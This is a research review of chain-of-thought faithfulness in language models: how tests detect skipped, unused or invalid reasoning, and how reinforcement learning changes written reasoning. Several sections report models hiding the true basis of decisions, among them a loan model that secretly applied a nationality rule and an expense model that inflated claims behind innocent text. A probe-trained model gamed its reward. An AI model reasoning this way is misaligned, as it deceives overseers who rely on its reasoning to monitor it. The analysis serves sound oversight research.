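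The definition of disclosure seems to matter most. Suppose a model writes, "The professor says D, but I should work this out for myself," and then answers D. A keyword search counts this as disclosure, but a judge that looks for dependence doesn't, because the model has denied relying on the hint. Longer chains have more room for such remarks, so a length penalty could reduce mentions of the hint while increasing the share of honest explanations. The hint's position in the prompt also changed the scores considerably, which makes figures from different studies hard to compare.

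Even before training, the model disclosed hints more often in shorter chains, so the penalty might have raised the score by making short chains more common. To test this, the researchers combined the original model's disclosure rate at each length with the trained model's mix of lengths. For the strongest penalty they tested this way, the change in lengths left about 59% of the increase unexplained. The trained model disclosed the hint more often than the original did at the same length, and the researchers couldn't find out why.

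They also asked each model whether the hint had been a significant input to its answer, and they asked a second version with the wording reversed to cancel out any tendency to say yes. The penalised model more often answered that it had used the hint, even when both models were given the same chain of thought, written by the original model.

On balance, the second set of results is stronger because it covers more models and uses a definition closer to what an overseer wants to know. Arora and Zanette also report no hint score for a model trained without a penalty, and Xiong and colleagues found that ordinary training on mathematics alone can change a similar score. But all of these models are small, and the second group used a language model as its judge, which could make mistakes.

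The score also doesn't measure how often a model follows hints. If a model switched 100 answers to match hints and disclosed the hint in 40% of those cases, an overseer would miss 60. If it later switched 200 and disclosed the hint in 60%, the overseer would miss 80, despite the better score. Researchers who repeated an earlier version of the test on Anthropic's Claude models also found more disclosure when the hint was wrong than when it was right. They couldn't reproduce the earlier figures for DeepSeek-R1.

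A model can disclose a hint without showing its work. If the question were 41 × 31, it could say that it chose 1271 because a professor recommended it, without writing out any of the multiplication.

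## Whether the tests can tell skipped reasoning from unwritten reasoning

A model that writes only 1271 may have skipped the steps by remembering the product, or it may have carried them out without writing them down. Researchers look for skipped steps in five main ways. They measure the length of the response, cut the chain of thought short, insert an error into it, check each step, or classify the text by reading it. For the five responses to 41 × 31, each test would probably report the following:

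| Test | Full working | Bare answer | Merged step | Unused reasoning | Invalid step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Long | Shortest | Short | Long | Long |
| Truncation | Answer changes, if the model can't do without the steps | Nothing to cut | Same as full working | Answer stays | Answer usually stays |
| Inserted error | Answer changes, unless the model corrects the error | Nothing to alter | Same as full working | Answer stays | Answer usually stays |
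| Checking each step | Passes | Nothing to check | Passes, if the checker allows larger steps | Passes | Fails |
| Classifying the text | Reasoning | No reasoning | Reasoning, or a skipped step | Reasoning | Reasoning, or an error |

When the model writes only the answer, these tests can measure only its length, so none of them can show whether the model remembered the product or calculated it without writing out the steps.

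Length is also a poor guide to the other responses. Judged by length, a merged step looks like lost reasoning, while unused and invalid reasoning look like no change. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models as faithful or unfaithful, depending on whether the text seemed to reflect how the model reached its answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared several automatic measures with these labels. Given one faithful and one unfaithful chain, the number of steps told them apart about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

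Checking each step is the best way to find invalid steps. For arithmetic, a program can calculate both sides of every equation. It would reject 41 × 30 = 1240 and accept 41 × 31 = 1230 + 41. But it would also accept the single line 41 × 31 = 1271, which is correct but shows no working. The program also has to record which intermediate results appear, and someone has to decide how much calculation one line may combine before a step counts as missing. For reasoning in prose, the checker is usually another language model, and Taşaltı and colleagues found that these models can overlook an altered number.

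People who classify the text face the same problem with merged steps. Shen and colleagues' experts recorded "step skipping" more often than any other sign of unfaithfulness, at 24%, and a valid merged step could easily get that label. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that a transcript alone doesn't show whether the chain was necessary, so reading can't identify unused reasoning at all.

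### Cutting the chain and inserting errors

Both tests that change the chain come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They studied a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut each chain after every sentence and asked for an answer. In the other test, a second model rewrote one sentence so that it contained a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The scores below are roughly the average share of answers that changed:

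| Questions | Accuracy without and with a chain | Score, chain cut short | Score, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28%, 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42%, 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68%, 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 96%, 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The model depended least on its chain of thought where it could already answer without one. But more dependence didn't always mean a larger gain in accuracy. On LogiQA, the chain often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point.

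Lanham and colleagues also tested models on addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Models gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought more often when the sums were easier and when the models were larger. These tests are therefore most likely to indicate that the written steps don't matter when a large model does two-digit arithmetic.

Researchers have since used both tests in other settings. Yu and colleagues followed models through reinforcement learning with a causal-importance score based on truncation. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, inserted an error into one step of each, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue.

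With 41 × 31, researchers might change 1230 to 1240. A model that follows the error ends with 1281. Another might write that 1240 should be 1230 and then reach 1271. A third might give 1271 without comment, and the test would then have produced an invalid chain much like the one in the table.

Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 followed the error in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics problems and 40.9% on a harder collection, BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu had used different kinds of errors on the two sets, so they ran a matched comparison that altered only numbers. In that comparison, the model followed the error in 64.5% of cases on the harder set's arithmetic problems, about 16 times as often as on the grade-school ones. This is good evidence that difficulty matters more than the type of error.

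A low rate of following errors has two possible explanations, though. Suppose a model draws on the altered step with probability u and, when it does, notices and repairs the error with probability r. Then

share of errors followed = u × (1 − r)

A rate of 4% could come from a model that uses the step only 4% of the time and catches no errors (u = 0.04 and r = 0), or from one that always uses the step and catches 96% of errors (u = 1 and r = 0.96).

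The text after the error doesn't settle which explanation is right, because a model can detect an error without writing that it has. Jia and Mu used a language model to judge whether each recovery was silent or involved an explicit correction. The share judged silent ranged from 4% to 89% across four versions of the judge's instructions. Two people who labelled 500 continuations agreed with each other 97% of the time but with the original judge only 76% of the time, mostly because they labelled as silent some recoveries that the judge had labelled as explicit corrections. So most recoveries on easy problems were probably silent.

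### When the model could answer anyway

Truncation shows what a model can do without its written steps, which may differ from what it does when it has them. Someone who multiplies 41 by 31 on paper may also be able to do it mentally. If you take the paper away and they still answer 1271, they didn't need it, but they may have been using it when they had it.

A short calculation shows how much this matters on easy tasks. Let a be a model's accuracy with its chain and c its accuracy when it answers directly. Whenever both answers are right, they match, so

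share of matching answers ≥ a + c − 1

If a is 99% and c is 95%, at least 94% of the answers must match, whatever the model does with its chain. In a test that counts matching answers, the chain would appear hardly used.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found this pattern in three families of open models. They repeated Lanham and colleagues' comparison of answers with and without a chain of thought, and corrected for the models' bias toward certain answer letters. After the correction, accuracy accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the score (R² = 0.74). Bentham and colleagues therefore doubt that the score measures faithfulness at all.

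Reinforcement learning usually makes a model more accurate, and it may also improve the answers the model gives without any steps. A truncation score could then fall during training even if the model still used its steps as much as before. Yu and colleagues found lower causal importance on 19 tasks, which is good evidence that their model came to need its chains less on those tasks, but weaker evidence that it stopped using them.

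On right answers, a related test even gives results in the wrong direction. It removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability of the original answer changes. Angdembay and colleagues report an average change of 0.23 for chains the experts had labelled faithful and 0.41 for chains labelled as justifications made up after the fact. They suggest that a model that really solved the problem can work out the missing step again, whereas a made-up justification may stop making sense if any step is missing.

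The experts couldn't see inside the models either, so their labels may be wrong. A language model that read the same text agreed with them much better than the step-removal test did, but that could be because the experts and the model reacted to the same features of the writing. Angdembay and colleagues also found the same reversal in a second set of chains, where they had planted a hint and knew it had affected the answer because the answer changed, so faulty labels can't easily explain the whole result.

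One improvement is to measure c as well. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* compares each model's accuracy with and without a chain before interpreting how much individual steps matter. If c is low, a model that answers correctly after writing its steps probably needed them. But the measurement can go wrong. When asked to label texts as positive or negative without reasoning, Kimi-K2.5 was right only 3% of the time, although guessing would give about 50%, and stricter format instructions didn't help. The paper concludes that the model can't function without its steps, but a score so far below chance suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer.

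### How Claude added 36 and 59

A model may also calculate by a method that doesn't appear in its written steps. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used something like a memorised table to work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

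When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers think the model learned to add and learned to describe addition through separate processes, and that it learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training data.

They also checked that the internal table affected the model's output. In one test, the model predicted the publication year of a journal volume, which involved the same kind of addition. When they replaced the internal signal for "6 + 9" with the one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 + 9 does.

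Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, treat the addition as an example of a hidden shortcut, which they say researchers can detect only by looking inside the model. The example is weaker evidence about chains of thought than it may seem, because the model explained its answer afterward, when asked. But if it had written the same lines before the answer, they would have passed a check of each step, and a reader would have classified them as sound reasoning.

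It also complicates the idea of skipping, because the model did the addition without ever carrying a 1, on the page or internally. Barez and colleagues require a faithful chain to include the causes that matter for the answer, but not every internal operation. By that standard, a chain can be faithful when it merges steps, but not when it describes carrying that never took place.

### Loan decisions with a hidden rule

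*Do models say what they learn?* (Arditi et al., 2025) provides the clearest example of how two tests can disagree. Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to approve or reject invented loan applications. Each application listed the person's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses. The model wrote its reasoning and then its decision. In the main experiment, the hidden rule behind the reward was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

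The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it on 99.5% of 2,000 new applications. It mentioned nationality in 44% of its responses, about as often as before training, but never gave it as a reason. Instead, it described other facts differently depending on the applicant's nationality. For two applicants who differed only in nationality, it called a $1,090 shortfall a minor concern for the Canadian and a possible sign of financial strain for the American.

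Arditi and colleagues then took 1,200 responses whose reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the nationality in the application, kept the reasoning word for word, and had the model decide again. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same. When the application and the reasoning supported different decisions, the model usually followed the reasoning, so it was using its chain even though the chain left out how nationality affected the decision.

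*Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) reports a further test on the same model that seems to show the opposite. When forced to decide immediately, the model still followed the rule 73.6% of the time with its original instructions and 81.3% with instructions that didn't ask for reasoning. Guessing would give 50%, so the model kept about 48% and 63% of its lead over guessing, respectively. The post attributes the rest of the drop to the unfamiliar format.

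These results are compatible because the model could often apply the rule directly but tended to follow a chain when it had one. A truncation test would detect only the ability to apply the rule directly, and holding the chain fixed would detect only the tendency to follow it.

Readers of the loan experiment raised two objections to the 85% figure. One was that the reasoning often ends with a near-decision, such as a remark that the applicant is likely to repay the loan on time. Keeping that sentence almost fixes the outcome, much as keeping "1230 + 41 = 1271" would. In follow-up tests, 75% of decisions stayed the same when the model could add more reasoning, but only about 37% did when the researchers kept just the first half of the reasoning and let the model write the rest.

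The other objection was that the nationality had already determined the model's decision, and the model was using its own text as a convenient record of it. On this account, longer or more varied training would teach the model to use only the nationality. One of the researchers agreed that the text worked like a record, but nobody in the discussion tested whether such training would make the model rely less on its text.

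### Text left over from training

*Vestigial reasoning in RL* suggests why a model might keep writing text it no longer needs. A policy gradient reinforces text that accompanied the right answer, even if the text didn't help produce it. If the model later learns to reach the answer without that text, responses with and without it score equally well, so training doesn't push the model to drop it. The post compares such text to vestigial organs, which remain after losing their use.

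Some evidence for this comes from other rules in the loan experiment. After training, the model cited the relevant fact more often if citing it had tended to go with right decisions before training, and less often if it had tended to go with wrong ones. One rule approved only applicants who spent more than they earned. A model that reasoned sensibly about income would usually decide wrongly under this rule, so training favoured text that played the shortfall down. These changes were modest, and the method for deciding whether a response really used a fact was unreliable.

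For 41 × 31, the hypothesis predicts that a model would keep writing 41 × 30 = 1230 even after it stopped relying on that line. The response would be as long as before, and every step would still be valid. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a useless step has an advantage of zero.

One commenter on the post doubted that much useless text would survive if training strongly penalised length, the test questions resembled the training questions, and the reward depended only on the outcome. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably remove it. The loan experiment met the other two conditions, apart from a small reward for format, and its misleading text survived. But that text isn't a clear example of useless text, because the model's decisions still tended to follow what it had written.

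Another commenter described a clearer example, in which a model earned more reward for larger expense claims and lost reward if it openly planned to lie. The model learned to inflate its claims while writing innocent reasoning. It still inflated them when the commenter deleted the reasoning entirely, so it clearly wasn't using that text. However, because the reward penalised some of the text directly, the example doesn't show what an outcome reward alone would do.

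### Which tests to combine

For simple arithmetic, given an agreed limit on how much one line may do, a program that checks every line and lists the intermediate results can identify invalid steps and distinguish merged steps from missing ones. Detecting reasoning that a model writes but doesn't use requires a test in which the written reasoning and the question disagree. For example, researchers could ask for 41 × 31 but supply the working for 41 × 32 (41 × 30 = 1230, 41 × 2 = 82), leaving out the last line so that the model can't copy the result. A model that uses the working would answer 1312, and one that ignores it would answer 1271. The same test works on a merged step if the supplied working is "1230 + 82".

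A careful model might notice the mismatch and answer 1271 for that reason. Harder products, which the model can't do without written steps, offer a way to correct for this. On those, u should be close to 1, so the share of false workings that the model follows is about 1 − r. If r is the same for easy products, then

share of easy products on which the model uses its steps ≈ share followed on easy products / share followed on hard products

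If the model follows 20% of the false workings on easy products and 80% on hard ones, it uses its steps on about 25% of the easy products. The true share may be higher, because a model that already knows the answer can spot a mismatch more easily. Researchers would also need to run the test before and after reinforcement learning, and count only problems the model originally answered correctly.

This combination still can't show whether a model that ignores or omits a step did that step internally. Researchers would have to find a stored value such as 1230 inside the model, change it, and see whether the answer changes to match. Bai and colleagues found stored partial products in their tiny multiplication network, and Anthropic's researchers traced Claude's computation on individual examples. Neither group compared a model before and after reinforcement learning.

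## What a failed attempt to induce shortcuts shows

The most direct way to test whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to skip steps is to reward skipping. Worden and Shin (2025) tried this on two-digit multiplication in *Cheat Sheet*, a Stanford course project, and the model hardly changed. This null result means either that the model's written reasoning held up under pressure from the reward, or that the reward never put real pressure on it.

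### The experiment

Worden and Shin started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They gave it two-digit multiplication problems and scored its responses for shortcuts with a classifier based on BERT, a small language model that researchers often use to sort text. They then used PPO to make responses with high shortcut scores more likely.

| | Before training | After training |
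|---|---|---|
| Responses flagged as shortcuts | 0.2% to 0.5% | 0.3% to 0.6% |
| Correct answers | within 95.7% to 97.2% | within 95.7% to 97.2% |

Depending on the test, two to five per 1,000 responses were flagged before training and three to six after it. On plain arithmetic, the flagged share fell slightly.

Worden and Shin conclude that written reasoning is robust on simple tasks. Their result supports this most strongly for training with an ordinary outcome reward, which doesn't depend on the steps. Their own reward was meant to favour dropping steps, and the task was easy enough that a model might manage without some of them. If a model keeps writing its steps even under that reward, it should also keep writing them under an ordinary outcome reward.

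### Rewards that did change the reasoning

Other rewards have changed the written reasoning of similar models quite easily. For example, Arora and Zanette's length penalty sharply shortened the responses of a model that had also learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. Much of the lost text was padding, but the penalty clearly weakened the model's habit of writing at length.

A second case involves arithmetic with hints. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, each training prompt came with a suggested answer, and 75% of the suggestions were right. A model could therefore score about 75% by copying, without doing any arithmetic. The researchers altered the chain of thought and the hint separately and measured how far each change shifted the model's answer. If C is the shift from changing the chain and P the shift from changing the prompt, their score is

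(C − P) / (C + P)

The score is positive if the chain of thought matters more and negative if the prompt does. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it became increasingly negative during training, whether the researchers flipped the hint's sign, doubled the hint or replaced it with a random number. The model came to rely on the hint more than on its own reasoning.

The starting model matters too. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* describes language models that play chess. When a model had first learned to predict the best move directly, reinforcement learning produced strong play but reasoning that didn't fit the chosen move. Models that had first learned from sequences of several moves played about as well, and their reasoning stayed consistent with their moves. Worden and Shin's model had learned from long written solutions, which is more like learning from sequences of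 moves than from single best moves. Its reasoning may have survived because of this earlier training rather than because the task was simple.

Xiong and colleagues' work gives some support to the optimistic reading, since chains of thought became easier to monitor early in training. But they found that this improvement depended on the training data, especially on how varied it was and whether it included instruction-following tasks. A training set of two-digit products has very little variety.

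So a reward can change what a model writes, even on easy problems. Why did this one fail?

### How rarely the model produced a shortcut

A policy gradient can only reinforce what the model samples. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of successful behaviour that the starting model already shows. Worden and Shin's starting model almost never showed the behaviour they wanted to reward.

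If 0.4% of responses are shortcuts, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one is

1 − 0.996¹⁶ ≈ 6%

Roughly fifteen batches in sixteen would contain no shortcuts, and 100 batches would contain about six in total. The true number may be even lower, because a classifier that wrongly flags 0.4% of ordinary responses would produce the same rate if the model never took a shortcut.

Rarity slows learning even when there are many samples. In the simplest case, one parameter sets the odds that a model takes a shortcut. If shortcuts make up a share x of responses, the expected update to that parameter is proportional to x(1 − x). This product is about 0.004 when x is 0.4% and 0.16 when x is 20%, which is about 40 times as much.

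In *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved a more general version. For any one prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most proportional to the standard deviation of the reward across the model's responses, raised to the power 2/3. If the rewards hardly vary, the gradient nearly vanishes, even if the average reward is far below what the model could earn. The same holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates. They expect the problem to arise when training tries to reverse something a model already does, which in this case is writing out its working.

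In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model a list of links in a star-shaped network and asked for the path from the centre to a given end point. With ten branches of ten points each, the model never found the path, and none of four training methods taught it to. All four methods worked on networks with three branches of three points, where the model was right about 20% of the time before training. So the methods were sound, but on the large networks the model had no occasional successes to learn from. Adding problems with five branches of five points to the training data provided those successes, and the model then learned to solve the large networks too with ordinary training.

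A behaviour with a rate of 0.4% could still have grown, though. In the earlier parity calculation, a behaviour that began in 0.1% of responses reached half of all responses after ten rounds. But that calculation assumed a very large number of samples and a reward every time the behaviour occurred, whereas Worden and Shin used small batches and a much less reliable reward.

Responses that weren't flagged may also have contributed to the training signal. A classifier can give a graded score, so a response can earn slightly more than others without being flagged. Suppose fifteen responses in a batch score 0.01 and one scores 0.05. The last one is far from being flagged, but it has a positive advantage and the others have slightly negative ones. Many PPO programs also divide the advantages by their standard deviation within the batch. In this example, the high scorer would then get about +3.9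 and the others about −0.26, the same as if it had scored 1 and they had scored 0.

So if the reward was graded, rarity alone can't explain the null result. But dividing by the standard deviation enlarges accidental differences as much as real ones. If the response scored 0.05 because it contained the word "just", training would reinforce that word.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* for learned reward models, which score responses much as Worden and Shin's classifier does. They proved that training with even a perfectly accurate reward model can be extremely slow if the reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the model being trained is likely to write. A classifier can perfectly separate obvious shortcuts from obvious full solutions in a test set and still barely distinguish one full solution from another,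 and the model in this experiment wrote almost nothing but full solutions.

### What the classifier rewarded

The classifier relied on phrases such as "I'll just guess". The shortcut examples it learned from also had wrong answers, and the reward that Worden and Shin describe has no term for correctness. Shortcut reasoning requires a correct answer, so the training never clearly rewarded it.

| Response to 41 × 31 | Shortcut reasoning? | Resembles the classifier's shortcut examples? |
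|---|---|---|
| "1271" | Yes | Only in being short |
| "I'll just guess 1250" | No, the answer is wrong | Closely |
| "I'll just guess", then the full working and 1271 | No, the steps are there | In its wording |
| Full working and 1271 | No, if the model uses it | No |

The experiment was meant to encourage the first response. But that response has no telltale phrase and its answer is right, so the classifier may well have scored it below the second. A model that maximised this score would probably have learned to announce guesses or to get products wrong.

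The model did neither. The flagged share stayed below 1% and accuracy stayed above 95%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because PPO failed to produce even the crude behaviour that the classifier rewarded. But the results are equally consistent with training that barely changed the model.

Another project from the same Stanford course shows how much training on a learned score can change a model. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown. The reward came from a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. This probe predicted whether the model's answer would be right. Over 100 training steps, the average probe score rose from 0.47 to 0.99, while the score from a program that checked the answers fell from 0.30 to 0.17.

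The model had learned to write in the style that the probe associated with right answers. Yeung and Ramaswamy counted stock elements such as "step by step", "therefore" and numbered steps. Every response from the model trained on the probe had at least three of these, compared with 15% of responses from a model trained on the ordinary reward. One response used every number once, as the rules require, but its answer, (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), equals 84, and the target was 25.

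The two projects differ in model, task and algorithm, so the comparison is loose. But Yeung and Ramaswamy's starting score of 0.47 suggests that there were already plenty of differences between responses for the probe to detect, whereas in Worden and Shin's experiment, at most about one response in 200 counted as a shortcut at the start.

### Feedback on whole responses and on single tokens

Worden and Shin also raise the lack of token-level feedback. Their classifier gives PPO one score for a whole response, without indicating which tokens earned it. If the response contains 200 tokens of correct working and one skipped multiplication, PPO can easily fail to link the score to the skip.

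This can't be a complete explanation, because outcome rewards also arrive once per response and change models a great deal. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain why that works. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training changes each token's probability by a small fraction δ, the whole product changes by a factor of

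(1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₂)(1 + δ₃)… ≈ 1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + δ₃ + …

Training each token on the score of the whole response is therefore approximately the same as training the whole response on that score. The approximation holds only if each token's probability changes little. If the probability of every token in a 200-token response rises by 0.1%, the response becomes 1.22 times as likely, and adding up the changes instead of multiplying them gives 1.20. If each rises by 1%, the two figures are 7.3 and 3. The program that generates the responses must also assign nearly the same probabilities as the program that trains the model.

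Zheng and colleagues leave PPO out of their analysis because they found it hard to obtain reliable value functions, and Worden and Shin have a point here. The value function's predictions are supposed to give PPO the missing token-level feedback. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) checked such predictions by having the model finish a response from different points and comparing the results. PPO's value function correctly predicted whether the chance of success rose or fell 50.3% of the time early in training and 45.9% at the end, which is about as good as guessing. In one response, the chance of success fell by 99 percentage points when the model wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution, but the value function predicted a slight rise.

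A modified value function improved final mathematics scores by 7.0 and 8.4 points in two models, so better token-level credit is clearly useful. With λ = 1, however, a poor value function mostly adds noise to PPO's updates without biasing them, and more samples can average out that noise.

Assigning credit to individual steps also doesn't help much if the model never succeeds. Two of the methods that failed on Prakash and Buvanesh's large networks work this way. One of them, VinePPO, restarts the model from intermediate points to see how often it succeeds from there. It learned in fewer iterations than ordinary training on the small networks, but on the large ones every restart failed, so every step got zero credit.

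The researchers then estimated the value of each step with a stronger model that could solve 65% of the large networks. About half the steps now received some credit, but the weaker model being trained still learned nothing useful and often ended up repeating characters. The researchers suspect that the two models worked too differently.

Skipping steps on a two-digit product is also an easy case for whole-response rewards, because the model makes the main choice in its first few tokens, when it either starts the working or writes the answer. Worden and Shin's point would matter more for a model that writes 20 steps and skips one of them.

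### What makes a null result informative

Statisticians have long warned against reading "no significant difference" as "no difference". Harms and Lakens (2018) write in *Making 'null effects' informative* that researchers commonly make this mistake by misusing traditional tests. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* explains that an effect may be absent, or real but hard to detect with the available data. In a training experiment, four things help distinguish these cases.

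A **positive control** is a case in which the effect is known to be present, used to show that the experiment could have detected it. Prakash and Buvanesh's small networks served as one. Two would have been useful for Worden and Shin. Planting correct but terse responses among ordinary ones would have shown whether the classifier finds them. Training a model that already took shortcuts fairly often would have shown whether PPO could make them more common. Their comparison of one model before and after training includes neither control.

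A training run can be stable and still teach the model nothing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a stable run in which a 14-billion-parameter model was trained to fix software bugs but gained no new ability. Its average reward stayed flat at about 0.18, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Yeung and Ramaswamy logged their model's distance from its starting point alongside its reward and accuracy, which shows that the model changed. Worden and Shin's accuracy and flagged shares look just as they would if training had done nothing. The most useful additional figure would be the average classifier score during training. If it rose while the flagged share stayed the same, the model was learning something that the threshold hid. If it stayed flat, PPO failed to optimise the reward, and the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when PPO succeeds.

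**Enough samples.** To compare two rates p₁ and p₂ with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), the number of responses needed in each condition is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

| Flagged share before and after | Responses needed per condition |
|---|---|
| 0.4% and 0.6% | about 19,500 |
| 0.4% and 1% | about 3,000 |
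| 0.4% and 2% | about 720 |
| 0.4% and 5% | about 190 |

In a sample of 1,000 responses, a rise from 0.4% to 0.6% would be six flagged responses instead of four, even though it is a 50% increase. The small increases in Worden and Shin's results and the slight fall on plain arithmetic are therefore weak evidence unless the samples were very large.

The formula also assumes that responses are independent, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that shortcuts cluster on particular questions. When researchers generated new responses to questions that had already produced a confirmed shortcut, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%. There are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers to multiply, so a sample of 19,500 has to repeat some, and repeats add less information than new problems.

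All the responses from one trained model also reflect the randomness of a single training run. *Why2Speak* found that changing the random seed could affect the results more than changing the reward. Twenty thousand responses can therefore be enough to measure one trained model very precisely without showing what a second run would have produced.

**An upper bound on the effect.** No experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero, but it can show that the effect is smaller than some stated size. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends that researchers first decide on the smallest effect they would care about and then test whether they can reject anything that large. A simpler habit, which *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* illustrates, is to give the confidence interval and say which effects it still allows. For a measured rise from 0.4% to 0.6%, the 95% intervals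 would be roughly these:

| Responses per condition | Change in the flagged share |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.4 to +0.8 points |
| 5,000 | −0.1 to +0.5 points |
| 20,000 | +0.1 to +0.3 points |

Worden and Shin's study meets this criterion best. Even 1,000 responses, though too few to detect the rise, would be enough to rule out a rise of one percentage point. Their training almost certainly didn't make flagged responses common.

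The bound applies only to what the classifier flags. If the classifier catches a fraction s of all real shortcuts and raises no false alarms, the true share is the flagged share divided by s. A flagged share of 0.6% means 0.75% real shortcuts if the classifier catches 80% of them, but 12% if it catches 5%. For a classifier that looks for "I'll just guess", a catch rate as low as 5% on silent, correct shortcuts is plausible. Without an estimate of s, the study can't put a useful limit on how common shortcut reasoning is.

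### A better version of the experiment

The first thing to measure is how often the starting model gets two-digit products right when it has to answer immediately. If it rarely does, that alone would explain why it kept writing out its steps.

For arithmetic, the program that checks every line and the test with altered working, both described earlier, can replace the classifier. For anything the program can't parse, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* offers a method. It used a language model to apply eight criteria to correct responses only, then reviewed the flagged ones by hand. The review confirmed 14 of the 17 responses flagged on problems published after the models' training data ended.

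The reward should multiply a score for a right answer by a score for missing steps. Yeung and Ramaswamy tried this with their probe, multiplying its score by the checking program's. A wrong answer could then earn at most 0.1, whatever its probe score, and accuracy no longer collapsed. In the multiplication task, "I'll just guess 1250" would earn nothing, while "1271" with no steps would earn the full reward.

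Before reinforcement learning, the researchers should make sure the model sometimes takes correct shortcuts. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) used a similar method on Countdown, first training models on examples of particular habits such as backtracking. Reinforcement learning then strengthened backtracking and checking but weakened some of the other habits. The first stage doesn't need much data. On some datasets in the 2023 experiments by Razin and colleagues, reinforcement learning after supervised training on 1% of the inputs reached 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them.

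A mixture with about 20% bare answers and 80% full workings would match the starting rate at which all of Prakash and Buvanesh's methods worked. It would also make the measurement cheaper, since telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,100 responses per condition. From the same mixed model, the researchers would then start several runs with each of four rewards:

| Reward | What the runs are for |
|---|---|
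| Right answer with steps missing | Positive control: shortcuts should rise |
| Right answer with steps complete | Control in the other direction: shortcuts should fall |
| Right answer only | The question itself |
| Random | Shows how far the measures drift by themselves |

If shortcuts rose under the first reward and stayed level under the third, that would be good evidence that an outcome reward doesn't teach the model to skip written steps on this task. If shortcuts didn't rise even under the first reward, although the model was visibly changing and most batches contained correct shortcuts, Worden and Shin's interpretation would have much stronger support than it does now.

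Runs with planted shortcuts test whether training spreads shortcuts, not whether it creates them. A second set of runs should therefore start from the original model and use batches of several thousand responses instead of 16. At a rate of 0.4%, a batch of 4,000 would contain about 16 shortcuts, enough for training to reinforce them without planting.
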